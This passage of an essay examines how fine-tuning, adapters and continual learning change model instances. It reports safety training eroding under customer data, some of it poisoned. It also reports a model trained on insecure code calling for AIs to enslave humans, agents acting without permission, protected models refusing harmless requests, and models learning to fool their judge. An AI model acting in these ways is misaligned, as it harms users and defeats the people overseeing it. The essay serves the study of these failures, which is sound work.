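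The effect of one step can be estimated. Let g_user be the gradient of the customer's loss, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let L_safe be the loss on a set of harmful requests paired with proper refusals, with gradient g_safe. A training step of size η subtracts η·g_user from the weights, and to a first approximation the safety loss becomes

L_safe(θ − η·g_user) ≈ L_safe(θ) − η (g_safe · g_user)

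The product g_safe · g_user is positive if a change that helps the customer's task also helps refusals, and negative if the two conflict, in which case the safety loss rises. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't check the sign. Good safety training may also leave g_safe close to zero, because the model is already near the lowest safety loss it can reach. This approximation then predicts almost no change, but moving away from a low point in most directions raises the loss, so enough steps can still make the model less safe.

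Researchers call this kind of loss *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns a second task overwrites what it needed for the first. Qi and colleagues showed early on, in 2023, that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a safety-trained model more willing to produce harmful answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies, which found that fine-tuning with low-rank adapters can also weaken safety, and that a few harmful examples in one language can weaken it in several languages.

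### Three tasks and one starting model

Alssum and colleagues tested whether methods developed to prevent forgetting also preserve safety training. They imagined a company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tunes it on whatever data a customer uploads. The company controls the training procedure but not the data.

They began with LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it safety training on 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then trained rank-8 adapters for three separate tasks: solving school maths problems (5,000 examples), classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (5,000), and programming in Python (10,000). In a second round, they replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Finally, they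 sent the tuned models harmful requests from three public test sets, and a separate model judged whether each reply was unsafe.

The methods against forgetting differ in what they hold in place:

- *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the safety task and penalises changes to the important ones. The penalty for weight i is (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i^safe)², where F_i is its estimated importance.
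- *Learning without forgetting* (LwF) runs the customer's examples through both the original and the changing model and penalises differences in their internal activity. It needs no stored safety data.
- *A-GEM* keeps some safety examples and computes g_safe from them. If g_safe · g_user is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient before taking the step.
- *Dark experience replay* (DER) keeps harmful prompts together with the scores the safety-trained model gave to possible next tokens, and penalises departures from those scores.
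- *Refresh learning* mixes stored safety examples into the customer's data and adds a brief unlearning step before each learning step.
- *MagMax* acts after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the customer's data.

In the round with harmful data, Alssum and colleagues dropped three of these methods and added three published defences (SafeInstr, Lisa and SafeLoRA). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply.

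| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
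| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0 | – | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – | – | – | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 |

Of the harmless datasets, school maths damaged safety the most. The model tuned on it gave unsafe replies to two-thirds of the harmful requests, though its training data contained only arithmetic word problems. With DER, the figure was 0.5%, and the share of maths problems solved fell only from 24.8% to 22%. EWC, which penalises changes to individual weights, did much worse on both safety and skill. It left the maths model unsafe on 44.8% of requests and cut the share of coding problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%.

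A-GEM nearly matched DER on harmless data but did worse than DER when the customer's data contained harmful examples. In that case, the safety data and the customer's data train the model to respond in opposite ways to the same requests. A-GEM removes the conflict from each training step, but that evidently wasn't enough.

LwF's results need some caution because its rates with and without harmful data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which looks more like a copying error than a real result. When Alssum and colleagues raised the harmful share of the maths data from 10% to 20%, LwF's rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6%, while DER's rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. With 30% harmful data, DER's rate was still only 4.8%.

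DER performed best overall, but the paper's claim that it outperforms existing safety methods is too strong. When a tenth of the data was harmful, Lisa had slightly lower rates of harmful output on maths and code, though DER solved more coding problems (19.5% against 17.1%). On two other models tuned for maths, DER's harmful output rate was much lower than Lisa's for Mistral-7B (7.1% against 19.5%) but higher for Gemma-2B (4.0% against 0.6%), where DER still solved far more problems.

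The protection also made the models more cautious. After training on partly harmful data, models protected by DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%, mostly because they refused almost no requests of any kind. A security tester who asks legitimate questions about attacks would notice the difference.

These models are small and old, and their safety training was limited by commercial standards, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a current commercial model. Encouragingly, DER needed few stored safety examples to protect against it. It used only 250 for the maths task, and with 50 its unsafe rate was still only 3.5%.

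When a customer returns with new data every few months, each round of fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned in earlier rounds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, trained models on a series of human preferences one after another. They argue that a standard loss overwrites earlier lessons because it gives every example equal weight. Their method gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. It also splits each new adapter update into a part that overlaps with earlier updates and a part that doesn't, and shrinks the overlapping part. They report that this retains earlier preferences better than existing methods. When a model keeps learning during use, the sequence of updates becomes much longer.

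### Effects outside the subject of the training

Besides causing forgetting, fine-tuning on a narrow subject can add behaviour that has no obvious connection with that subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of the tuned model's answers were plainly hostile or harmful, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

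Unlike a model that has lost its safety training, the tuned model still refused most direct requests for harmful content. A test containing only requests that a model should refuse could have missed the change.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The hostile answers largely disappeared, so the code alone was not sufficient to cause them. A plausible explanation is that the original training made a general tendency to act against the user more probable, because that tendency would account for all 6,000 examples. In the control, plain helpfulness accounts for the same code.

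OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious case, in which the company's own models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the other responses. The prompt explained only some of this difference. OpenAI had also trained its models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more probable, and one of the scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the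 same task, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get a higher Nerdy score in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

OpenAI applied the score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because it reused text the models had written, some of which mentioned goblins. The company did not report a training run without the Nerdy score, which would have directly tested whether the score caused the increase without the prompt, but the parallel rise is hard to explain otherwise.

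Removing the habit took longer than finding its cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding product.

The goblins came from the developer's own training of the shared weights, so everyone got them. If they had come from a customer's adapter, they would have appeared only in that customer's instance. But within that instance, the adapter is active in every situation, including those the customer didn't have in mind. If a toy shop trains its assistant to be whimsical with children, the same adapter is active when a parent asks about a choking hazard.

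### How far apart are two customers' models?

The studies above mostly compare a tuned model with the original. Alssum and colleagues' results can also be used to compare customers, although that was not the study's aim, because all three models in the first row of the table started from the same checkpoint and went through the same procedure. Neither the maths problems nor the film reviews contained anything harmful, but a customer who uploaded the maths problems would have received a model that answered 66.0% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 6.2% for a customer who uploaded the film reviews.

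If each reply counts simply as safe or unsafe, the divergence from the maths model to the review model on these requests is at least

0.66 × ln(0.66/0.062) + 0.34 × ln(0.34/0.938) ≈ 1.2

The true figure can only be higher, because averaging over requests and sorting replies into two classes both hide differences. It is more than three times the 0.37 in the invented example of the lawyer and the security tester.

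Two models with similar unsafe rates can still differ in which requests they refuse. With harmful data in the mix, ordinary fine-tuning produced unsafe rates of 76.7% for maths and 86.9% for code, only about 10 points apart, but the two models could have disagreed on anything from 10% to 36% of the requests. Very low rates limit how much two models can disagree. DER's maths and review models, at 0.5% and 0.7%, can have disagreed on at most 1.2% of the requests. They agree this closely because DER pulls every customer's model towards the same stored scores, which also pulls the models towards each other on requests like the stored ones.

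In the round with harmful data, DER narrowed the range of rates of unsafe replies across the three tasks from 10.2 points to 4.2, but widened the range of unnecessary refusal rates from 0.4 points to 7.2. The review model refused 8.9% of harmless requests and the code model refused 16.1%. A provider that checked only for unsafe replies would conclude that its customers' models had become more alike.

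Two law firms would probably upload data much more alike than maths problems and film reviews, so the typical gap between real customers could be smaller than 60 points. But Betley and colleagues' control experiment shows that similar datasets can still produce models that behave differently. Their two datasets contained the same flawed code and differed in why the users wanted it, and only one produced a hostile model. A provider that sorted its customers by industry, or even by the code they uploaded, would have put both in the same group.

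Chance also makes adapters differ. Training usually presents the examples in random order and starts *A* from random numbers, so even two customers with identical data would get slightly different adapters. Alssum and colleagues report a single figure for each method and task, without a range over repeated runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points, but it could explain the differences of less than a point between DER and Lisa.

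## What happens when an instance's weights keep changing in use?

Once a law firm's adapter has been trained, the firm's instance differs from the reference checkpoint but no longer changes, so someone can test it before the firm's lawyers start using it. If training continues during use, there is no finished version to test. Each update also starts from the weights left by the previous one, so its effect depends on all the updates before it.

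Some proposed methods compute the weight changes by generating an adapter from text, and others train the model on the text as it arrives.

### Turning a document into an adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs weights for another network. The language model processes a document with its own weights frozen, and the hypernetwork turns the model's internal activity at each layer into the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter. Long documents are split into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, and each chunk adds 8 to the adapter's rank. The operator then removes the document from the context and attaches the adapter, and the model answers questions about the document from its altered weights. The adapter lasts as long as the operator keeps the file.

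The hypernetwork learns to do this from many documents *c*, each with questions *x* and the answers *y* that the model gave while it could see the document. Its training minimises

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+ΔW(y | x) )

where ΔW is the adapter's correction. In other words, the adapted model without the document should answer like the original model with it. Once this training is complete, a new document needs only one pass through the hypernetwork.

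On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as the same model did with the passage in its context. Producing an adapter took less than a second, whereas training one on generated questions took over 100 seconds and gave worse answers. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the hypernetwork's training may have built in the assumption that later questions will concern the document. That would be a drawback in an assistant that keeps the adapter attached all day.

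Each of these adapters comes from a single document, but an operator could produce new ones as the instance gains experience. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly from a supervisor's comments. Because the adapters come from text, the operator can store and edit the text and generate the weights when needed. The updates are partly legible because a person can read the comments, though not the weight changes the hypernetwork generates from them.

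### Training on the text as it arrives

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model train on whatever it is reading. It predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts its weights, as in its original training. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens it takes one step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (average gradient over batch i)

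The step changes only some of the weights. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which draws information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Tandon and colleagues update the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release. Attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, so the model depends on the updated weights for anything earlier.

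Before release, the developer runs the same update procedure on many training texts and adjusts the initial weights so that the model predicts well after the updates. In use, the model also trains on its own writing once it has produced enough to fill a batch, so a chance choice of words can alter its weights.

With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of text, this model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, which covers the whole text, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at exact recall, finding a pass-key hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The lawyer's assistant might therefore pick up the style of a long case file this way but fail to recall the date of the hearing.

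The experiments reset the updated layers before each document. Although the weights change during a session, what the model learns is lost when the session ends, as with in-context learning. An operator could instead save the weights overnight and reload them in the morning. We can't infer from results on single long texts how well a model would perform after months of saved updates.

### Scale, and who gets their own weights

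Charakorn and colleagues ran their main tests on a 2-billion-parameter model and further tests on models with 4 and 7 billion. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) have since generated adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time when given the correct preceding text, up from 63.4% without an adapter. Devine and colleagues work for the company that developed the method, and predicting tokens is an easier test than answering questions. Still, a model's size alone no longer looks like a barrier to generating adapters for it.

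Methods that update weights by gradient steps during use have been slower to scale to large models. Tandon and colleagues' models ranged from 125 million to 3 billion parameters. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes Hope, a model whose layers update at different rates, so that some adapt quickly while others retain older learning. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers also added its multi-speed layers to a Llama model with 8 billion.

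A preprint from November 2026 describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights to improve at maths. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session restarted from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated.

No frontier product is known to update weights continually for each user. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no frontier model with this ability at the time of publication. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, describes ChatGPT and Claude Code as personalising through remembered details and notes.

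Companies can already buy something closer to a model whose weights keep changing in use. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory automatically retrains customers' open-weight models from feedback on their work. Its clients include Harvey, which uses it for contract analysis. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* lets customers train open-weight models on the logs of their own agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders say they train a model for each team, largely through adapters. These accounts come mostly from the sellers, and they describe instances that belong to a company or a team. In the near future, therefore, a law firm is more likely than a single lawyer to have its own model with changing weights.

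### The same lessons in a different order

A model that learns one customer task can lose some of its safety training, and in a long series of updates, each one can erase some of what the model learned from earlier ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it persists in large language models. The order of the updates also affects the result, even when they don't contradict each other.

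Suppose a tiny model scores how formal a letter should be. It adds a weight w₁ if the letter goes to a court and a weight w₂ if the matter is urgent, and both weights start at 0. Lesson A is a non-urgent letter to a court, lesson B is an urgent letter to a court, and the correct score for both is 1. After each lesson, training makes the smallest change to the weights that gives that lesson the correct score.

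| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w₁, w₂) after the first lesson | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Weights after the second lesson | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Score for lesson A | 1 | 1 |
| Score for lesson B | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score for an urgent letter to a friend | 0 | 0.5 |

When the model learns lesson A first, it already answers B correctly, so training on B changes nothing. When it learns B first, training divides the adjustment between the two weights, and learning A afterward makes its answer to B wrong. The two instances also respond differently to an urgent letter to a friend, which was in neither lesson. They would give the same results on a test that covered only lesson A.

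Each repeat of both lessons would halve the remaining error, which is one reason replaying old examples helps. But an assistant in use may be trained on each lesson only once. Many combinations of weights in a large network also fit the same lessons, so even repetition may not make two instances' weights converge.

An operator can avoid the order effect by computing every correction from the original weights and adding them up, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Doc-to-LoRA combines the chunks of a document this way. In the toy example, though, the corrections (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) add up to (1.5, 0.5), which fits neither lesson. Charakorn and colleagues combined about 40 chunks with near-perfect recall, but only one chunk contained the fact they asked about, so the others had little to contradict. Months of a customer's documents would probably conflict more.

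### Three small models learn three tasks

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) measured how models change over a short series of updates. They gave each of three models one rank-8 adapter and trained it on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements by their stance on interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. Each model saw 500 examples per task, once each, so training on a task took only about 31 weight updates. They did not replay examples from earlier tasks.

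They tested every checkpoint on all three tasks. They also measured each checkpoint's divergence from the released model on a fixed set of other questions, using the probabilities of the reply's first token. The table gives average accuracy on the three tasks, then the divergence. The averages for the released models are calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | As released | After finance | After science | After arithmetic |
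|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40%; 0 | 52.2%; 3.02 | 43.8%; 3.68 | 32.0%; 8.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43%; 0 | 53.7%; 0.49 | 57.8%; 0.66 | 48.5%; 3.80 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38%; 0 | 52.4%; 0.47 | 61.0%; 0.37 | 59.1%; 3.27 |

The finance stage raised every model's accuracy on the finance task by 28 to 33 percentage points. Gemma lost most of that gain after the science stage, when its finance accuracy fell from 54.7% to about 31%. Llama's fell by about 2 points, and Qwen's didn't fall. By the end, Gemma was on average 19 points worse at the first two tasks than it had been just after learning each one.

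Training on arithmetic lowered arithmetic accuracy in all three models, from 34% to 14% for Gemma, from 44% to 24% for Llama and from 49% to 38% for Qwen. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to stop working through the steps, although the study didn't test this. Llama's average was still higher at the end than at release, so anyone who checked only the average would have approved the update, even though arithmetic accuracy had halved from about 51%.

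Divergence is only a rough warning of lost accuracy. Qwen's divergence rose from 0.37 to 3.27 in the arithmetic stage, while its average accuracy fell by only 2 points. A measure based on the first token reacts strongly to changes in answer format, such as a bare number instead of a sentence. Across the 18 checkpoints from two task orders, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was weak in the reversed order alone (−0.29).

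Reversing the order of the tasks changed the final average from 32.0% to 40.7% for Gemma, from 59.1% to 56.5% for Qwen, and from 48.5% to 50.3% for Llama. The differences for Qwen and Llama are somewhat larger than the standard deviations between repeated runs, which were between 1.2 and 2.0 points, but with only three runs for each order they could still be due to chance. The order therefore clearly mattered only for Gemma. The final divergences from the released model were fairly similar in both orders, at 8.02 and 7.45 for Gemma. These figures don't measure the distance between the two final versions, which Paula and colleagues did not report.

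The study's models had a billion parameters or fewer, and its three benchmark tasks poorly represent a person's working life. It also didn't measure refusals. But it shows that about a hundred small updates can remove an ability that a model had at release.

### The cost of separate weights, and the risk of shared ones

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that giving each user different weights undoes the savings from processing many customers' requests together. How much is lost depends on how much of the model is private to each user. Adapters keep most of the savings, full copies keep none, and Tandon and colleagues' method falls in between. In their 760-million-parameter model, 88 million weights change in use, so serving 256 users would take about 30 times the memory of one model, compared with about twice for the adapters in the earlier example. Hope would need more memory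 because nearly all its weights can change.

Continual updates also require computation while the customer is using the system. Generating an adapter takes a single pass, but test-time training calculates gradients as the model processes text. According to the essay, ordinary chat services will therefore probably keep shared, frozen weights for now. Its predicted first uses are updates that a provider computes once and shares among many users, such as training on recent news, and custom models for companies. A company that pays over $200,000 a year for a senior engineer might well pay for a model trained on its code and internal discussions.

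The cheapest way to learn from customers would be to pool their experience in one model. But if the shared weights learn from a law firm's drafts for a secret merger, someone at a rival firm could ask about the companies involved and get an answer based on those drafts. The operator can control which customers' sessions load which stored notes, but it can't separate customers this way when the learning is in shared weights, because every request uses the same weights. The operator could remove names before training, but how a firm values a takeover target may be confidential too, and pooling is meant to spread that kind of skill.

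Pooling also lets one customer harm the others. Transformer warns that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Separate weights would confine the damage to the instances those users trained.

Using fewer sets of weights is therefore cheaper, but using more protects confidentiality better. Adapters offer an affordable compromise, in which organisations share a model for public knowledge and each adds a private adapter. Large organisations also keep information confidential between teams, so they may want an adapter for each team, which Engram already offers. At current costs, Chan's scenario of a separate model for every Fortune 500 company looks much closer to reality than her scenario of a continually learning assistant for half of all adults. Some individuals may still want such an assistant. *guardian angel*, an essay on Gwern's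 website, proposes a model that serves a single person and updates its weights in real time, initially for demanding users.

### Is text enough?

Many researchers expect AI systems to do most useful work without changing their weights. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform society even if they never learned continually. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the reasoning that longer context windows with better retrieval might do the job of human memory without working like it, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

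The essay also gives the opposing case. Context windows are limited, and finding the right item among millions of tokens is hard. Learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AGI, makes the stronger claim that real understanding has to be in the weights. Some people at AI companies have been optimistic that continual learning would arrive soon. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, though products on sale late in the year don't yet support his prediction. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that even Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

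Experiments so far suggest that whether an instance learns better through its weights or from text in its context depends on what it has to learn. For facts, text is still better. Doc-to-LoRA performs worse than a model that can see the document, and so does the method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), although that paper reports better results than earlier adapter generators. For skills, the evidence leans towards weights. Devine and colleagues cite work on an 8-billion-parameter model in which adapters generated from files of instructions beat putting the same files in the context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which a model studied two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language when it began the second, but with three layers updating at different speeds,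 it kept nearly all of the first.

An instance can also use an adapter and text together. Charakorn and colleagues got slightly better answers on two sets of questions about long documents when the model had both the adapter and the text than when it had only the text. The lawyer's assistant could still receive dates and client instructions as notes, which the lawyer can check, and learn her drafting style through an adapter.

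## How close does this come to individual brain-like AGIs?

The lawyer's assistant and the security tester's assistant started out as the same finished model, and each has since learned a little on its own. A *brain-like AGI* is a hypothetical general AI that uses learning algorithms like the brain's and keeps learning for as long as it runs. It would start out knowing almost nothing. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at Astera, has written a series of posts on how to make one safe. When pressed for a date, he expects superintelligent versions in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure about both ends of that range.

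### Same code, different lives

In Byrnes's picture of the brain, summarised in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the cortex learns from scratch, like a neural network that starts with random weights. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain evolved reflexes and drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Together they run a kind of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and favours plans predicted to bring reward. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the learning procedure and the reward function, and the system would learn the rest from experience. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what reward function would keep such a system from being indifferent to human welfare.

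He argues that even a desire for justice comes, directly or indirectly, from the built-in part. His evidence includes small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour. He also points to MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning ahead. If its reward function always returned zero, it would produce random moves forever and never develop a cause of its own to pursue.

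However, the reward function doesn't fully determine what the system will want. Byrnes gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. People don't generally make that their aim, even when they understand evolution well. Suppose two systems with identical code receive reward when the people around them seem pleased. One learns in a law firm and comes to care about careful wording, and the other learns in a security company and comes to care about finding security holes that everyone else missed. They would have different concepts, skills and desires, and comparing their source code wouldn't reveal these differences.

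Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes says the opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, and people who talk about "evolutionary pretraining". He counts Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, as a supporter. If evolution gives each cortex something like a pretrained model, people share a large inherited core and are more like instances of one language model than Byrnes's account suggests.

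### Does real learning need changing weights?

How individual a language-model instance can become depends partly on what it can learn from notes. Byrnes distinguishes learning from keeping track of things. A video game updates a player's inventory without learning anything, and writing down a hearing date is much the same. In March 2026 he argued that "real" continual learning gives a system new ways of thinking about the world, and that each new idea can support further ones. He wrote that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert.

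Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail because the concepts in linear algebra build on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is.

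The argument depends on how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes text. Write hₗ(t) for the model's internal activity at layer l and token position t. Each layer works from the layer below it, at the current position and earlier ones:

hₗ(t) = Fₗ( hₗ₋₁(1), …, hₗ₋₁(t) )

Layer 4 at the 72nd token can't use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. A model with L layers can take at most L steps in sequence before it has to choose a token. If understanding eigenvectors from nothing takes more steps than that, the model can't do it in one pass, and its weights haven't changed by the next pass. When a student reads a book about eigenvectors, the connections in her brain change, so after a few weeks she can understand a sentence that made no sense to her at first.

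In the comments, a reader whom others address as Alex replied that written reasoning gets around this limit. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so a model with L layers can take up to T × L sequential steps while writing T tokens. A model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to itself, and its early layers could then pick up the idea quickly. The stored activations for that explanation would serve the same purpose as updated weights. Alex thought reinforcement learning could train models to write such explanations and to try another when the first doesn't help.

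Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more pages of textbook, which it reads "with fresh eyes" for every new token. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra. The chosen token also carries little information from one pass to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, far less than the activity of a whole layer. When another commenter raised this bottleneck, Alex said he was claiming only that language models might be able to work well enough despite it.

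They didn't reach agreement. Alex later accepted that Byrnes would be right if no suitable text existed. He still found it plausible that such a text would exist for some near-future model, though a bit less so than before. He added that AI systems might automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Another reader found Byrnes's argument convincing but wondered whether a small change to the architecture would invalidate it.

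Nobody in the thread had run the experiment. In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, a model that learned from context lost much of one language when it started learning the other, which fits Byrnes's view. But that model already had concepts such as verb and case, so the test mostly measured how well it retained new material, which is easier than forming new concepts.

Commenters in the thread also argued about whether a frozen network can copy another system's learning. Byrnes imagined training a transformer on the moves of a program that gets steadily better at an Atari game. He expects the transformer to reproduce the play it saw but not to keep improving beyond it, because it would have to imitate millions of weight changes with fixed weights. One commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered a published counterexample, then conceded that he had misread its main graph. Someone else reported a small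 network that had learned to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. It had trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning correctly up to step 100. This shows that a frozen network can carry out some learning procedures, but the slot machine rule only requires keeping a few running averages.

Notes can be very useful even if Byrnes is right. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and better retrieval from long context windows will make text-based learning "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, and it points out that models already write summaries for themselves when a context window fills up. On Byrnes's view, though, the lawyer's and tester's assistants would think with the same concepts and would differ in facts, habits and effective goals. These differences are enough to matter for safety, since the agents that Liang and colleagues tested needed no new concepts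 to start acting without permission.

When a commenter pointed Byrnes to Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into an adapter, he called it a cool idea but said it wasn't real continual learning. By his standard, even an instance with its own weights could be far from a brain-like AGI.

### Comparing the two, feature by feature

A company could train a brain-like AGI for years and then copy it. The copies would start with the same knowledge and desires, then diverge. They would resemble instances of one language model more closely than two separately trained AGIs would.

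| Feature | Language-model instance | Copy of a trained brain-like AGI | Brain-like AGI raised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns individually | Notes, an adapter or some of its weights | Everything after the copying | Nearly everything |
| What it has in common with others | The pretrained model | Everything before the copying | Source code and reward function |
| What can change its motives | Notes, or training on new data | Experience, under a fixed reward function | Experience, under a fixed reward function |
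| What a person can read | Notes, but few of the weights | Source code, but little of what it has learned | Source code, but little of what it has learned |
| How to reset it | Clear the notes, detach the adapter or restore the weights | Restore the original | Restore an earlier backup |
| How to merge it with another | Pool notes or add adapters, with possible conflicts | Possibly average the weights soon after copying | No simple method |

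In brain-like AGIs, the share of learning that is individual can grow over time. If one trains for 20 years and its copies then spend a year apart, they have spent about 95% of their lives as one system. After another 19 years apart, that share falls to half. A memory store capped at 8,192 tokens can't grow like this, because new notes push out old ones. It is also tiny compared with the training the instances share. Byrnes estimates that a person would need a century without sleep to read the code in one public training collection.

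Instances whose weights change can diverge further, especially with a design like Hope, in which nearly all the weights can change. Such an instance could become as individual as a copied brain-like AGI if its learning keeps working over years, which nobody has demonstrated.

Businesses have a reason to want AIs that learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher tells her this is a standard image-recognition problem. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that people are valuable because they can learn such a task without anyone building a training pipeline for it. An AI that learned this way would also become specialized to its laboratory.

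#### Motives

In Byrnes's picture, a brain-like AGI keeps its knowledge and desires somewhat separate. It learns facts by predicting what it will observe, while its desires come ultimately from reward. The reward function operates throughout its life, so copies continue to share its influence even as they come to want different things. A language model has no such division, so the same weights or the same note can affect both what an instance believes and what it tries to do. Most deployed instances also receive no reward signal that could correct them.

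It is disputed whether a language model's values would survive years of weight changes. Developers can train a model to follow a written description of a good character. Byrnes thinks this works because the model learned from human writing, in which people who promise to be honest usually are. If people had always lied right after making that promise, the same training would produce a model that lies. He therefore expects the method to become less reliable as the weights move away from their pretrained state.

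One commenter suggested repeating the character training throughout the model's life, and pointed out that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes answered that the training needs something to judge the model's behaviour. A judge that changes along with the model could drift with it. If the judge is fixed, strong training would teach the model to fool it, and weak training might eventually fail to correct the model's drift.

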